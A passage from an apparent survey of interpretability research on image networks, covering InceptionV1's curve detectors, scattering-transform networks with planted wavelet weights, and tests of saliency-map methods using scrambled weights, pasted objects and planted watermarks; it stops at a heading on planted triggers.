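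The other 45 percent came from images in which Cammarata had seen no suitable curve. The researchers attribute it to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They have some evidence of labelling errors. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and found faint curves hard to judge. When the team visualised what had activated the neuron in doubtful images, many appeared to contain subtle curves. But the visualisations show features that were active in the previous layer, which has curve detectors of its own. If one of those had responded to noise, the visualisation would still have shown a curve, so this method cannot distinguish a faint curve from a false alarm.

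Drawing curves let the researchers control orientation and radius and record the neuron's response to each combination. The best drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and fill made little difference. Two straight lines meeting at an angle produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. But for some drawings, a barely visible change moved the activation by several standard deviations. The neuron's response to a particular image can therefore be hard to predict, even though "curve detector" describes its behaviour well overall.

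The researchers also rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons and recorded the activations of all ten. Each neuron's activation, plotted against the angle, forms a single bump called its tuning curve. As one neuron's response fades, the next one's rises, which suggests that the ten are rotated versions of the same feature. However, their preferred angles are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and some smaller ones.

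Other researchers had found similar units using methods from neuroscience. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes many units in an image classifier that respond selectively to the curvature of boundaries. Their selectivity approaches that of well-studied neurons in V4, an area of the primate visual cortex.

### From edges to curves

Many algorithms could produce these responses. To find out which one InceptionV1 uses, the researchers examined the weights between neurons. A weight can be interpreted once the functions of the two neurons it connects are known.

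Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, summarises the sequence the researchers found. Gabor filters combine into "proto-lines", which combine into lines and early curves, which combine into the finished curve detectors. At each step, a neuron has positive weights from neurons that detect simpler shapes lying along the shape it detects. For instance, short lines tangent to a curve excite the detector for that curve. The early curve detectors, in layer 3a, still respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, a flaw the researchers call an echo.

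Olah and colleagues describe the last step, from 3a to 3b, in the most detail. Each finished detector takes input from a 5 × 5 grid of positions, so it has 25 weights for every early detector. Let e<sub>φ</sub> be the activation of the early detector with orientation φ, and let w<sub>θφ</sub>(d) be the weight that connects it, at offset d, to the finished detector with orientation θ. Leaving out line detectors and other inputs, the activation of the finished detector at position p is

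c<sub>θ</sub>(p) = max(0, b + Σ<sub>φ</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> w<sub>θφ</sub>(d) · e<sub>φ</sub>(p + d)),

where b is a constant.

When φ equals θ, the positive weights in the 5 × 5 grid form an arc in the shape of the curve. The finished detector therefore fires when early detectors of its own orientation are active at many points along that arc. When φ is opposite to θ, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve facing the opposite way reduces the sum. This would explain why the detectors in 3b have no echoes. When the two orientations differ slightly, the weights are often larger on the side of the arc where the two curves are better aligned.

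These grids of weights are a simplification. InceptionV1 first compresses the channels of 3a into a smaller set, then sets negative values to zero, and then applies its 5 × 5 filters. The researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the step in between. They also found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

### Rotated copies and their wiring

The ten detectors share one pattern of wiring, turned to ten different angles. In Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, the name for this kind of symmetry is equivariance: rotating the image has the same effect as switching from one neuron to another. For a rotation by α, the weights approximately satisfy

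w<sub>θ+α, φ+α</sub>(R<sub>α</sub>d) = w<sub>θφ</sub>(d),

where R<sub>α</sub> rotates the offset d by the same angle.

Under this rule, a detector for the top of a circle has positive weights from early "top" detectors along an arc that bulges upwards, while a detector for the right-hand side has positive weights from early "right" detectors along an arc that bulges to the right. Because the type of early detector and the direction of the arc change together, anyone who understands one of these detectors can work out the other.

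The wiring is simpler when only one end of a connection has an orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other. Their inputs have no orientation, so the detectors differ only in how their weights are rotated. Circle detectors have no orientation themselves but combine curve detectors of all orientations, each at its own position around the circle.

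The symmetry is imperfect in practice. Olah and colleagues chose four curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing to illustrate the symmetry. They warn that a member of a family may be wired slightly differently, which someone who studied only the shared pattern would miss.

They also tested whether they could predict what a different network would learn. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 and forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very poorly but learned curve detectors and several other neuron families also found in InceptionV1, which they regard as a successful prediction. The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so they were predicting only which shapes would appear in them.

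A theorem from *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) may help explain why trained networks develop such wiring. It applies when a symmetry of the input, such as rotation, carries over to the network's output in a regular way, and when the network's function essentially determines its weights. Some choice of weights then computes the same function and respects the symmetry in every layer. An ImageNet classifier meets the first condition only loosely, because most photographs have a clear top and bottom, so the theorem does not strictly predict the families of rotated detectors in InceptionV1.

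### Building the curve detectors by hand

If this account of the weights is right, researchers should be able to build working curve detectors from it alone. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah presents such a copy as one answer to the worry that researchers may be fooling themselves. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Olah set the copy's parameters, about 50,000 in total, without looking at those of InceptionV1.

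*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the two networks on drawn curves. The hand-built neurons responded roughly as the learned ones did across a range of radii and orientations. Unlike the learned neurons, however, they cannot handle variations in colour and texture.

Rabiza concludes from the close resemblance that the researchers' account accurately reflects how the curve circuit is organised. The comparison alone cannot support that conclusion, but the copy does prove that edges, lines and early curves, connected as described, are enough to produce this pattern of responses. Without the copy, one could suspect that the many unexplained small weights produced it.

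The copy does not prove that InceptionV1 detects curves only in this way, because a curve detector of a completely different design might match the same plots. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm comes from its weights, and if the researchers overlooked something there, the copy probably lacks it too.

Drawn curves are also an easy test for a copy that leaves out small weights. Suppose a detector has 10 connections of weight 1 and 200 connections of weight 0.05. A curve on a blank background may activate mainly the 10 strong inputs, so a copy with only those connections would match the original closely. In a photograph of grass that activates all the inputs equally, the weak connections together would contribute as much as the strong ones. The hand-built copy's trouble with texture fits this pattern but doesn't show which connections are responsible.

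A harder test is to replace InceptionV1's learned curve detectors with the hand-built ones and measure the network's accuracy on photographs, as Lindeberg and colleagues did with idealised filters in ConvNeXt. The test needs a baseline with the curve detectors ablated. If removing them barely lowered accuracy, good accuracy with the copy would be weak evidence that it matches the original.

Olah reports that in a simpler intervention on another part of InceptionV1, his team removed a neuron that detects right-facing animal heads with necks, and the network then misclassified animals facing right. This is direct evidence that the neuron affects classification, which a match between tuning curves cannot provide.

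### The unexplained perpendicular lines

The curve detectors also respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve, on both its inner and outer sides. The researchers call this combing. In the feature visualisations, short strokes clearly stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb.

Some neurons in the third layer detect a line with several shorter lines protruding from it, and later curve detectors use these neurons as inputs. This partly explains how combing arises, but why training produces this arrangement is less clear. Combing might help detect fur or objects such as wheels, whose spokes meet the rim at right angles. It might also be only a by-product of a convenient way to build curve detectors.

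Combing is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, because the researchers saw it in many networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. There is also weak evidence of it in a macaque, where an image optimised to excite a V4 neuron contained a circular shape with lines protruding from it.

The comparison with the hand-built network does little to test the combing part of the account. Plain arcs have no perpendicular lines, so a copy without combing could match the original perfectly on them. To test for combing, researchers would have to add perpendicular lines to the drawings and see whether both networks respond the same way.

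### Filling the gaps between the neurons

The gaps between the ten preferred angles provide another way to test whether the rotated family is complete. If it is, the layer should also contain detectors for the missing angles, even if no single neuron is devoted to them. The researchers had already partly explained this in 2020. Other neurons in the layer, which they called double curve detectors, respond to curves at two different angles and help cover the gaps.

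A sparse autoencoder can find features that are spread over several neurons in this way. It approximates a layer's activations x as a weighted sum of learned directions,

x ≈ z<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … ,

and its training keeps nearly all of the z values at zero for any one input. Suppose one neuron responds to curves at 80 and 260 degrees, and another to curves at 80 and 170 degrees. Only a curve at 80 degrees activates both. A feature that needs both neurons to be active can therefore single out that angle, although neither neuron does so by itself.

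In 2024, Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers and found additional curve detectors in the gaps. The method also split some neurons that respond to several unrelated things into features that each have a single meaning. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new detectors fill most but not all of the gaps.

This is a limited validation of the method. The autoencoder had no information about angles, and the gaps were known four years earlier, so the prediction was specific and could have failed. But success was fairly likely, because photographs contain curves at every angle and the double curve detectors already carried information about the missing angles. Any method that describes the layer's activations well with enough sparse features would probably cover them.

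The test also covers only one family of features. Researchers know which curve detectors to expect because the family repeats one feature at different rotations. They have no such list for most of the other features that an autoencoder produces, so they cannot tell which of those are artefacts. Even for the new curve detectors, finding the feature does not show whether the next layer uses it. An interchange intervention could test this by changing one detector alone and checking whether the circle detectors in that layer respond accordingly.

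Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to find features in deeper layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes features in layer 4b for animals facing left and animals facing right, mainly in the part of the layer with 5 × 5 filters. These fit Olah and colleagues' earlier finding that, among neurons, mirrored pairs become common in the middle layers as rotated families become rarer.

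### One circular feature or many detectors

Fel, Cammarata and colleagues argue that the number of curve detectors an autoencoder finds is an artefact of the method. A curve can have any orientation around a circle, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder represents each feature by a single direction, so it has to divide the circle into slices. Fel and colleagues instead group several directions into a block and treat the block as one feature. The size of the block's activation indicates whether the feature is present, and the position within the block indicates which version.

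Fel and colleagues first tested the approach on artificial data made by adding together circles, spheres and other known shapes. For each shape, the blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance on average, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53 percent. But the test favoured their method, because they generated the data using the same assumptions they had used to design the blocks.

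In InceptionV1, a single block responded to curves at every angle. As a drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's output traces a closed loop. Fel and colleagues decomposed the loop into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn. The first three account for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance. If the others are ignored, any weighted sum of the block's outputs depends on the curve's angle θ as

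r(θ) = m + Σ<sub>k=1,2,3</sub> (a<sub>k</sub> cos kθ + b<sub>k</sub> sin kθ).

Seven numbers then determine the response at every angle, much as a few fixed filters determine the response of a steerable filter. On this account, the layer may still hold information about curves at angles that none of its neurons prefer, and a later neuron could respond to such a curve by combining neurons tuned to other angles.

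Ten evenly spaced neurons with smooth, overlapping tuning curves would also produce a loop made up mostly of slow waves, so the loop does not prove that the network treats orientation as a single feature. Fel and colleagues' evidence for a single feature is that one block can reconstruct the whole loop, but that result depends on their choice to allow blocks.

This matters when researchers use the curve detectors to test interpretability methods. Fel and colleagues introduce the detectors as a case with a known answer, but conclude that both the neurons and the autoencoder's features are fragments of one circular feature. If that conclusion is correct, a method that finds separate detectors has split the feature, even when each detector responds to curves exactly as expected. If the correct answer is instead a family of separate detectors, a method that finds a single block has merged them.

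## Image networks that start from classical filters

Researchers disagree about which algorithm InceptionV1's curve detectors implement because they had to infer it from a trained network. Building a classical vision algorithm into a network before training avoids this problem, but training then changes the weights, so researchers have to find out how much of the algorithm remains.

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, started from the scattering transform, a method with no learned weights that Stéphane Mallat introduced in 2012. They built a network that computes the transform exactly, then trained it to classify textures while limiting how much its weights could change.

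### How the scattering transform describes a texture

Gravel looks much the same all over, although no two patches match pixel for pixel. A useful description of a texture therefore consists of averages over the image, such as the amount of fine vertical striping.

The transform first filters the image with wavelets, which are small wave-shaped filters at several scales and orientations. This network uses Morlet wavelets, which are essentially Gabor filters adjusted so that their weights add up to zero.

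The transform then takes the modulus (absolute value) of each response before averaging, because positive and negative responses would otherwise cancel. For example, the difference filter (−1, +1) applied to a row of pixels with the values 3, 5, 3, 5, 3 gives 2, −2, 2, −2. The average of these responses is 0 without the modulus and 2 with it.

That average can still be the same for an even texture and a patchy one. The row 3, 7, 3, 3, 3 gives responses of size 4, 4, 0, 0, which also average 2. So the transform filters these sizes again. The difference filter turns 2, 2, 2, 2 into all zeros and 4, 4, 0, 0 into 0, −4, 0. This second round measures how the strength of the first pattern varies across the image.

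A sequence of wavelets is called a path, p = (λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>q</sub>), where each λ stands for one scale and orientation. Starting from the image x itself, each step filters the previous result with the next wavelet ψ and takes the modulus:

U[λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>q</sub>]x = | U[λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>q−1</sub>]x ∗ ψ<sub>λ<sub>q</sub></sub> |.

A wide blur φ then does the averaging:

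S[p]x = U[p]x ∗ φ.

Each wavelet in a path is coarser than the one before, because taking the modulus leaves little fine detail.

To see what these averages retain, Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its scattering coefficients matched those of a photographed texture. The resulting images looked like the same kind of texture, but with the pixels arranged differently.

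### Weights that carry out an algorithm

Many networks have a layout modelled on an algorithm. If each layer has the form of one step of the algorithm, it can be said to perform that step whatever its weights are. Zhang and colleagues call this generic algorithmic interpretability. It is a weak explanation because it applies equally to a trained network and to one with random weights. ConvNeXt's processing at four grid sizes is a similar case.

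They aim for specific algorithmic interpretability, in which particular weight values correspond to particular operations. One should be able to identify a filter as, for example, a fine diagonal wavelet. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, even when the network's layout comes from an algorithm. They call the resulting mismatch the algorithmic alignment gap.

Their network has four to six blocks, each with five small filters: a blur and four oriented wavelets. Each block takes the modulus of the wavelet responses and discards every second row and column, so the same small filters cover a larger part of the image in each successive block, as in Burt and Adelson's pyramid. A path is a choice of one filter per block, so four blocks allow up to 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 paths. The scattering transform keeps the channels separate. The network also has weights that could mix neighbouring channels,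 but these start at zero.

Training has two phases. The first trains only a linear classifier on top of the frozen scattering part. The second trains all the weights, with a penalty of strength λ that grows with the distance between the scattering weights and their planted values. The experiments used λ values of 0, 0.1 and 1.

They justify staying close with a theorem about generalisation. With high probability, a network's error rate on new images exceeds its error rate on the training images by at most a margin roughly proportional to

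R / √M,

where R is the distance the weights may move and M is the number of training images. (Correct answers by too narrow a margin count as training errors.) Doubling the distance therefore requires four times as many images for the same guarantee. The theorem assumes that the starting weights do not depend on the training images and that small changes to the weights have only a small effect on the output. For the scattering network, the size of change that the researchers can prove harmless shrinks as R grows, so the full bound grows faster than the simple formula suggests.

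The theorem would also hold around random starting weights that met the same conditions, since it doesn't refer to wavelets. It gives reason to expect good performance on new images, but not to think that the planted algorithm survives.

### Accuracy and distance on four datasets

The experiments used four image datasets: DTD (textures sorted into 47 classes), EuroSAT (satellite images), MinC-2500 (photographs of materials) and SuroTex (surface textures). The three baselines were the fixed scattering transform, the same network with random starting weights, and an earlier design that keeps its wavelets fixed but learns how to mix the channels. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

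| Dataset and share of training images | Fixed scattering | Random start | Planted start, no penalty | Planted start, λ = 1 | Fixed wavelets, learned mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 10% | 17.2 | 11.1 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 6.9 |
| DTD, all | 35.4 | 34.1 | 43.3 | 40.8 | 21.9 |
| EuroSAT, 0.5% | 27.8 | 45.4 | 64.8 | 62.8 | 43.9 |
| EuroSAT, all | 87.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| MinC-2500, 0.2% | 9.0 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
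| MinC-2500, all | 40.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
| SuroTex, 2% | 34.7 | 49.0 | 60.1 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| SuroTex, all | 94.6 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 99.5 |

The planted start helps most when images are scarce. It beats a random start by 19 points with eight or nine EuroSAT images per class, but by only 2.5 with the full training set. On MinC-2500, whose photographs are the least like pure textures, the design with fixed wavelets scores 12 points higher on the full data. Its wavelets never change, so it must learn about materials in the later layers that mix the channels.

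Staying close to the algorithm reduces accuracy. The network with the strongest penalty did worse than the one with no penalty at every training size on all four datasets, though often by less than the variation between runs.

Zhang and colleagues plot the distances moved, relative to the size of the starting weights, but do not tabulate them. In the plots, networks that moved less tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, as the theorem predicts. The smaller gap was not always an advantage. On the full MinC-2500 data, the strongest penalty reduced it from 20.2 to 3.0 points by lowering training accuracy even more than test accuracy, which fell by 7 points.

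### Whether the algorithm survives training

The distance a network's weights have moved is a poor measure of how much its computation has changed. This distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so raising one weight by 1 moves the network as far as raising 100 weights from zero to 0.1. If every input is 1, the first change adds 1 to the output and the second adds 10. The planted network has many such zero weights between the channels that scattering keeps separate. Swapping two channels along with all their connections can also move the weights a long distance without changing the computation.

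The departures affect accuracy. On the full MinC-2500 data, the network with the strongest penalty classified 50.0 percent of test images correctly, against 40.6 percent for fixed scattering. Both have a linear classifier trained on top, so most of the gain must come from changes in the features. The planted algorithm therefore does not account for the correct answer on at least nine in a hundred test images.

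Zhang and colleagues checked whether the filters were still wavelets after training. A wavelet's weights must add up to zero. The typical filter in the fine-tuned networks met this condition much more closely than the filters that had started at random, although the worst filter met it less well as the training set grew. They also found the Morlet wavelet closest to each filter. Even among networks that had moved equally far, those with a planted start had filters closer to the Morlet family. With the strongest penalty, the fitted orientations, frequencies and widths hardly changed.

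As with ConvNeXt, the shapes of the filters don't determine what the network does with them. A perfectly shaped wavelet would pass a check of its shape even if it connected two channels that the scattering transform never combines.

Experiments on much smaller networks show that training can damage an algorithm that was correct at the start. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) gave recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, weights that solve simple language tasks almost perfectly. They then trained the networks further by gradient descent. On one task, predicting the next symbol in a string of balanced brackets, the networks' excess loss over the theoretical optimum rose from 0.8 to 1.0 percent with no penalty on large weights, and to 4.4 or 5.0 percent with standard penalties.

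Those standard penalties pull weights towards zero, whereas the one in the texture study pulls them towards the planted values, so the larger losses may not carry over. But a related result suggests that staying near the starting weights is not enough to keep a network correct. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) measured the training objective at weights around those of a correct network. With standard penalties, some nearby weights scored better on the objective than the correct ones but did worse on test data.

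However, a network that performs worse may still contain its planted algorithm. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) planted a program that counts one letter in a string, then trained the network to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the two counts differed by a fixed number, so the network could keep its old count and add a constant. Across their experiments, training typically left the old ability in place and added a small "wrapper" on top. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour.

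Researchers could test what happened in the texture networks by setting the weights between channels back to zero, replacing each filter with its nearest Morlet wavelet, and measuring accuracy without retraining. Lindeberg and colleagues made the same kind of swap in ConvNeXt. If accuracy fell to the level of fixed scattering, the gain would depend on the departures from the algorithm. An interchange intervention could go further by replacing one channel's activations with the values that the original transform computes for a different image. If the channel still plays its planted role, the output should change as the transform predicts.

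The synthetic textures also provide a test for fine-tuned networks. The original network gives the same output for a photograph and a synthetic image with the same scattering coefficients. If a fine-tuned network puts the two in different classes, it must be using information that the planted algorithm discards.

### Fixing the first layer

A simpler way to keep a planted filter from drifting is not to train it. Researchers have long placed a fixed bank of Gabor filters at the front of an image network and trained only the layers behind it. *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) is an early example. *GaborNet* (2019) instead trains each filter's parameters but requires the filter to remain a Gabor function. *Filter Bank Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) adds a penalty that pulls learned filters towards those in a fixed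 bank.

Researchers usually start a network from classical filters to improve generalisation, with mixed results. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) introduced VOneNets, which begin with fixed Gabor filters modelled on measurements from the primate visual cortex. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) tested this front end on small photographs degraded in 75 ways, such as by blur. Relative to an ordinary network, accuracy on the degraded images rose by 10.3 percent when the filters fed into a ResNet18, but only 2.8 percent with a VGG16. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly. Adding a model of the retina, which includes fixed difference-of-Gaussians filters, raised the gains to about 18 and 21 percent.

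The filters may account for only part of VOneNet's robustness. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that the VOneNet front end also adds random noise to the filters' responses, in imitation of real neurons, and that noise can itself make a network more robust.

The choice of filters can determine whether they raise or lower accuracy. In *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026), ResNet18 networks trained on images taken at a single camera distance averaged 92.06 percent accuracy without Gabor filters. With three versions of the filters, they averaged 88.24, 91.08 and 94.39 percent.

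A fixed front end provides a small but certain piece of ground truth for testing interpretability methods. The first layer's filters are known exactly, but which of them matter depends on the later layers, which remain opaque. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compares two front ends whose Gabor filters follow different statistics. The groups of filters that most influenced later layers differed between the two.

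### Using such networks to score interpretability methods

No published study seems to have used a scattering network or a fixed Gabor front end to score interpretability methods. The closest work is *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which sets all the weights of a 17-layer image network by hand so that it detects certain colours, counts their pixels and names the most common colour. Every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally to the result, so the researchers could score attribution methods, which rate how much each pixel influenced the output.

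One of these methods, integrated gradients, compares an image with a blank baseline. It passed when the baseline matched the images' true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed when the baseline was black. In an ordinary network, nobody would know which baseline was correct. The team concedes that its network does not fully resemble a trained one.

A planted scattering network could narrow that gap, because researchers can test a method on it before training and again afterwards. Before training, the answer key is complete. Apart from a constant and some rescaling, the score for class c is

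Σ<sub>p</sub> w<sub>c,p</sub> · S[p]x,

where w<sub>c,p</sub> is the classifier's weight for path p. Each path's contribution is simply its weight times its coefficient, and a method that ranks channels by importance should reproduce these products. It should also recover the scale and orientation that each channel stands for.

Researchers could make the test harder by adding a few connections between channels by hand and checking whether the method finds them. They would test the method on the fine-tuned network last, because that network's answer key is only as reliable as the interventions that confirm it.

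The test would also need a control without scattering. SuroTex provides a good candidate. On the full data, networks with planted and random starts reach almost the same accuracy (98.9 and 98.8 percent), but the filters that started at random are not wavelets. If a method reports a scattering transform in both networks, its results reflect its users' expectations.

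## Saliency maps tested against edge detectors and planted image features

The attribution methods that AttributionLab scored on a hand-built network are mostly used on trained image classifiers. There they usually produce a saliency map, an image whose brightest pixels are the ones the method rates as most important for the network's answer. At best, a saliency map shows where the evidence is in a picture, not what algorithm the network applies to it. The location can also be wrong, and researchers have looked for ways to detect such errors.

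### From gradient to map

Let S(x) be a network's score for one class, such as "dog", on the image x. The simplest saliency map gives each pixel i the slope of that score with respect to the pixel's brightness:

E<sub>i</sub> = ∂S/∂x<sub>i</sub>.

If the slope is 2, raising the brightness by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. Backpropagation, which calculates slopes for the weights during training, can also calculate the slopes for all the pixels in a single backward pass.

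A slope describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can be zero for an input that matters, as it was for the units of the OR gate. Researchers have therefore proposed many alternatives to using the slope.

| Method | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | each pixel's slope times its value |
| Integrated gradients | the average slope on the way from a baseline image to the real one, times the pixel's distance from the baseline |
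| SmoothGrad | the average map over many noisy copies of the image |
| Guided backpropagation | the gradient, with negative values set to zero at each layer on the way back |
| GradCAM | a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, with each channel weighted by its average slope |
| Occlusion | the change in the score when a patch of the image is covered |
| LIME and SHAP | the estimated effect of each region, from removing many combinations of regions |

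For a photograph of a bird, many of these maps show the bird's outline. The bird is usually the most prominent thing in the photograph, so a method that ignored the network could produce the same outline. The maps often look convincing anyway, because someone who expects the network to use the bird will probably take the outline as confirmation.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on the network. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers, in steps from the output back to the input. After each step they compared the new map with the original. A network with random weights can't recognise the objects in an image, so a map that explains how the trained network recognises them should change.

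The plain gradient and GradCAM maps did change. Guided backpropagation maps stayed nearly the same even with every weight scrambled, and so did Guided GradCAM maps, which are the product of the guided backpropagation and GradCAM maps. In the integrated gradients and gradient × input maps, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once. Saliency maps commonly show only absolute values, which hides the change in signs.

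In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of small image datasets and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks gave the shuffled label for over 95 percent of the training images and did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

The maps that changed least also looked most like the output of an edge detector. This is a classical filter, such as the Laplacian, that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network at all. Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to convolution itself, using a network with one layer. A one-dimensional version is easy to follow. Suppose an untrained network applies the difference filter (−1, +1) to a row of pixels, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The row 9, 8, 7, 12, 11, 10 has the differences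 −1, −1, 5, −1, −1. Only the 5 survives, so the score is the fourth pixel minus the third, and the slopes are

0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0.

The map marks the two pixels on either side of the jump, although the network has learned nothing. More generally, a pixel's slope in such a network depends only on which nearby filter responses are positive. That pattern is the same throughout an even region and changes at an edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest but do not prove that something similar happens in deeper networks.

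A method can fail these tests even if it works correctly. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network will respond mainly to the digit, and the correct maps for the trained and random networks may look alike. They built tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

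A saliency method can also pass the scrambling test for a bad reason. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that a map of random noise gets close to the best possible score, because two samples of noise have nothing in common. They add that scrambling only the upper layers should leave part of a faithful map intact. For example, if the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, scrambling the layers above them cannot make the lake affect the output. When they instead covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient, though it had done worse under scrambling.

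Their point about the upper layers cannot justify a map that stays much the same when every layer is random, but Yona and Greenfeld's point might. Failing a scrambling test is therefore good reason to be suspicious of a method, but the tests are a poor basis for ranking methods. They also don't show what the correct map would be.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Planting the decisive feature in the images gives at least a partial answer. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, onto photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the ten objects appeared in 1,000 images of each of the ten scenes, so the object gave no clue to the scene. They trained one network to name objects and another to name scenes.

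To check what each network relied on, they removed either the object or the scene from the test images.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

A good saliency map should therefore give the dog much more weight in the object network than in the scene network. GradCAM did best on this measure among the saliency maps. Yang and Kim also counted how often a map of the scene network gave the dog less weight than the scenery the dog had covered. GradCAM and the plain gradient did best on this second measure.

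For their third score, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until it had almost no effect on a network's output, though it still looked like a dog. In over 80 percent of images, most methods other than GradCAM and the plain gradient still gave the dog's region much more weight than before. This error is particularly misleading to someone inspecting a model, because a highlighted dog looks like a meaningful explanation.

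In a finer experiment, Yang and Kim trained ten networks to classify scenes, with dogs in every image of one scene type for the first network, two types for the second, and so on up to all ten. They expected the dog to matter less as it became more common. When they removed it from images of bamboo forests, accuracy on that class fell by 14 to 21 points in the first six networks and by at most 2 points in the other four. This is closer to a step than a gradual decline, so the networks provide a less graded scale than the design suggests.

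### Reading the score for a planted watermark

If both the bamboo and the dog reveal the label, the network can use either. The drop in accuracy shows that it uses the dog, but the correct weight for the dog in the map is unknown. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this problem by making the original image useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels by coin flip, and then added an artefact to every image with the positive label. The artefact was a watermark, a blur, a change in brightness or hue, or pixel noise.

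A network that ignores the artefact can be right only half the time on average. Of the 100 trained networks, 70 classified over 95 percent of the 200 test images correctly. A network that ignored the artefact would score that high by luck less than once in 10<sup>43</sup> tries. So for these 70 networks, a correct map should put nearly all its weight in the region where the artefact can appear, even for images without it, because its absence is just as decisive as its presence.

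Zhou and colleagues score a map by the share of its total weight that falls in this region F:

share = Σ<sub>i in F</sub> |E<sub>i</sub>| / Σ<sub>all i</sub> |E<sub>i</sub>|.

Suppose a watermark determines the label in every training image and covers 5 percent of the area, and a saliency map puts 30 percent of its weight on the watermark. An evenly spread map would put 5 percent there, so the watermark gets six times its even share. If the watermark covered 30 percent of the area, the same score would be no better than an even spread. Because the rest of the image isn't needed to predict the label, a correct map would put close to 100 percent of its weight on the watermark, so even the first map puts most of its weight in the wrong place.

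One way to take account of both limits is

(share − area) / (1 − area),

which is 0 for an even spread and 1 for a perfect map.

| Area of the region | Share of the map's weight | Times the even share | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 6.0 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 30% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 40% | 69% | 1.7 | 0.48 |

The last row is the average result for SHAP, the best of the five methods Zhou and colleagues tested. It looks worse than the first row by one measure and better by the other, because a region that covers 40 percent of an image can get at most 2.5 times its even share.

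None of the five methods came consistently close to 100 percent. They often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also gave more weight to watermarks in larger type, although people need the most help with hard-to-see ones.

When the bird also carries information, it should receive some of the credit. Suppose the network would be 50 percent accurate by coin flip, 80 percent with the bird alone and 100 percent with the watermark. The watermark adds 50 points to the coin flip, or 20 points if the network already uses the bird, for an average of 35. The bird adds 30 points to the coin flip and nothing if the network already uses the watermark, for an average of 15. These averages are called Shapley values, and they give the watermark 70 percent of the credit. SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values, and its maps shifted towards the bird as the bird became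 more informative when the artefact was a watermark, but not with the other artefacts.

### Triggers planted in an ImageNet classifier

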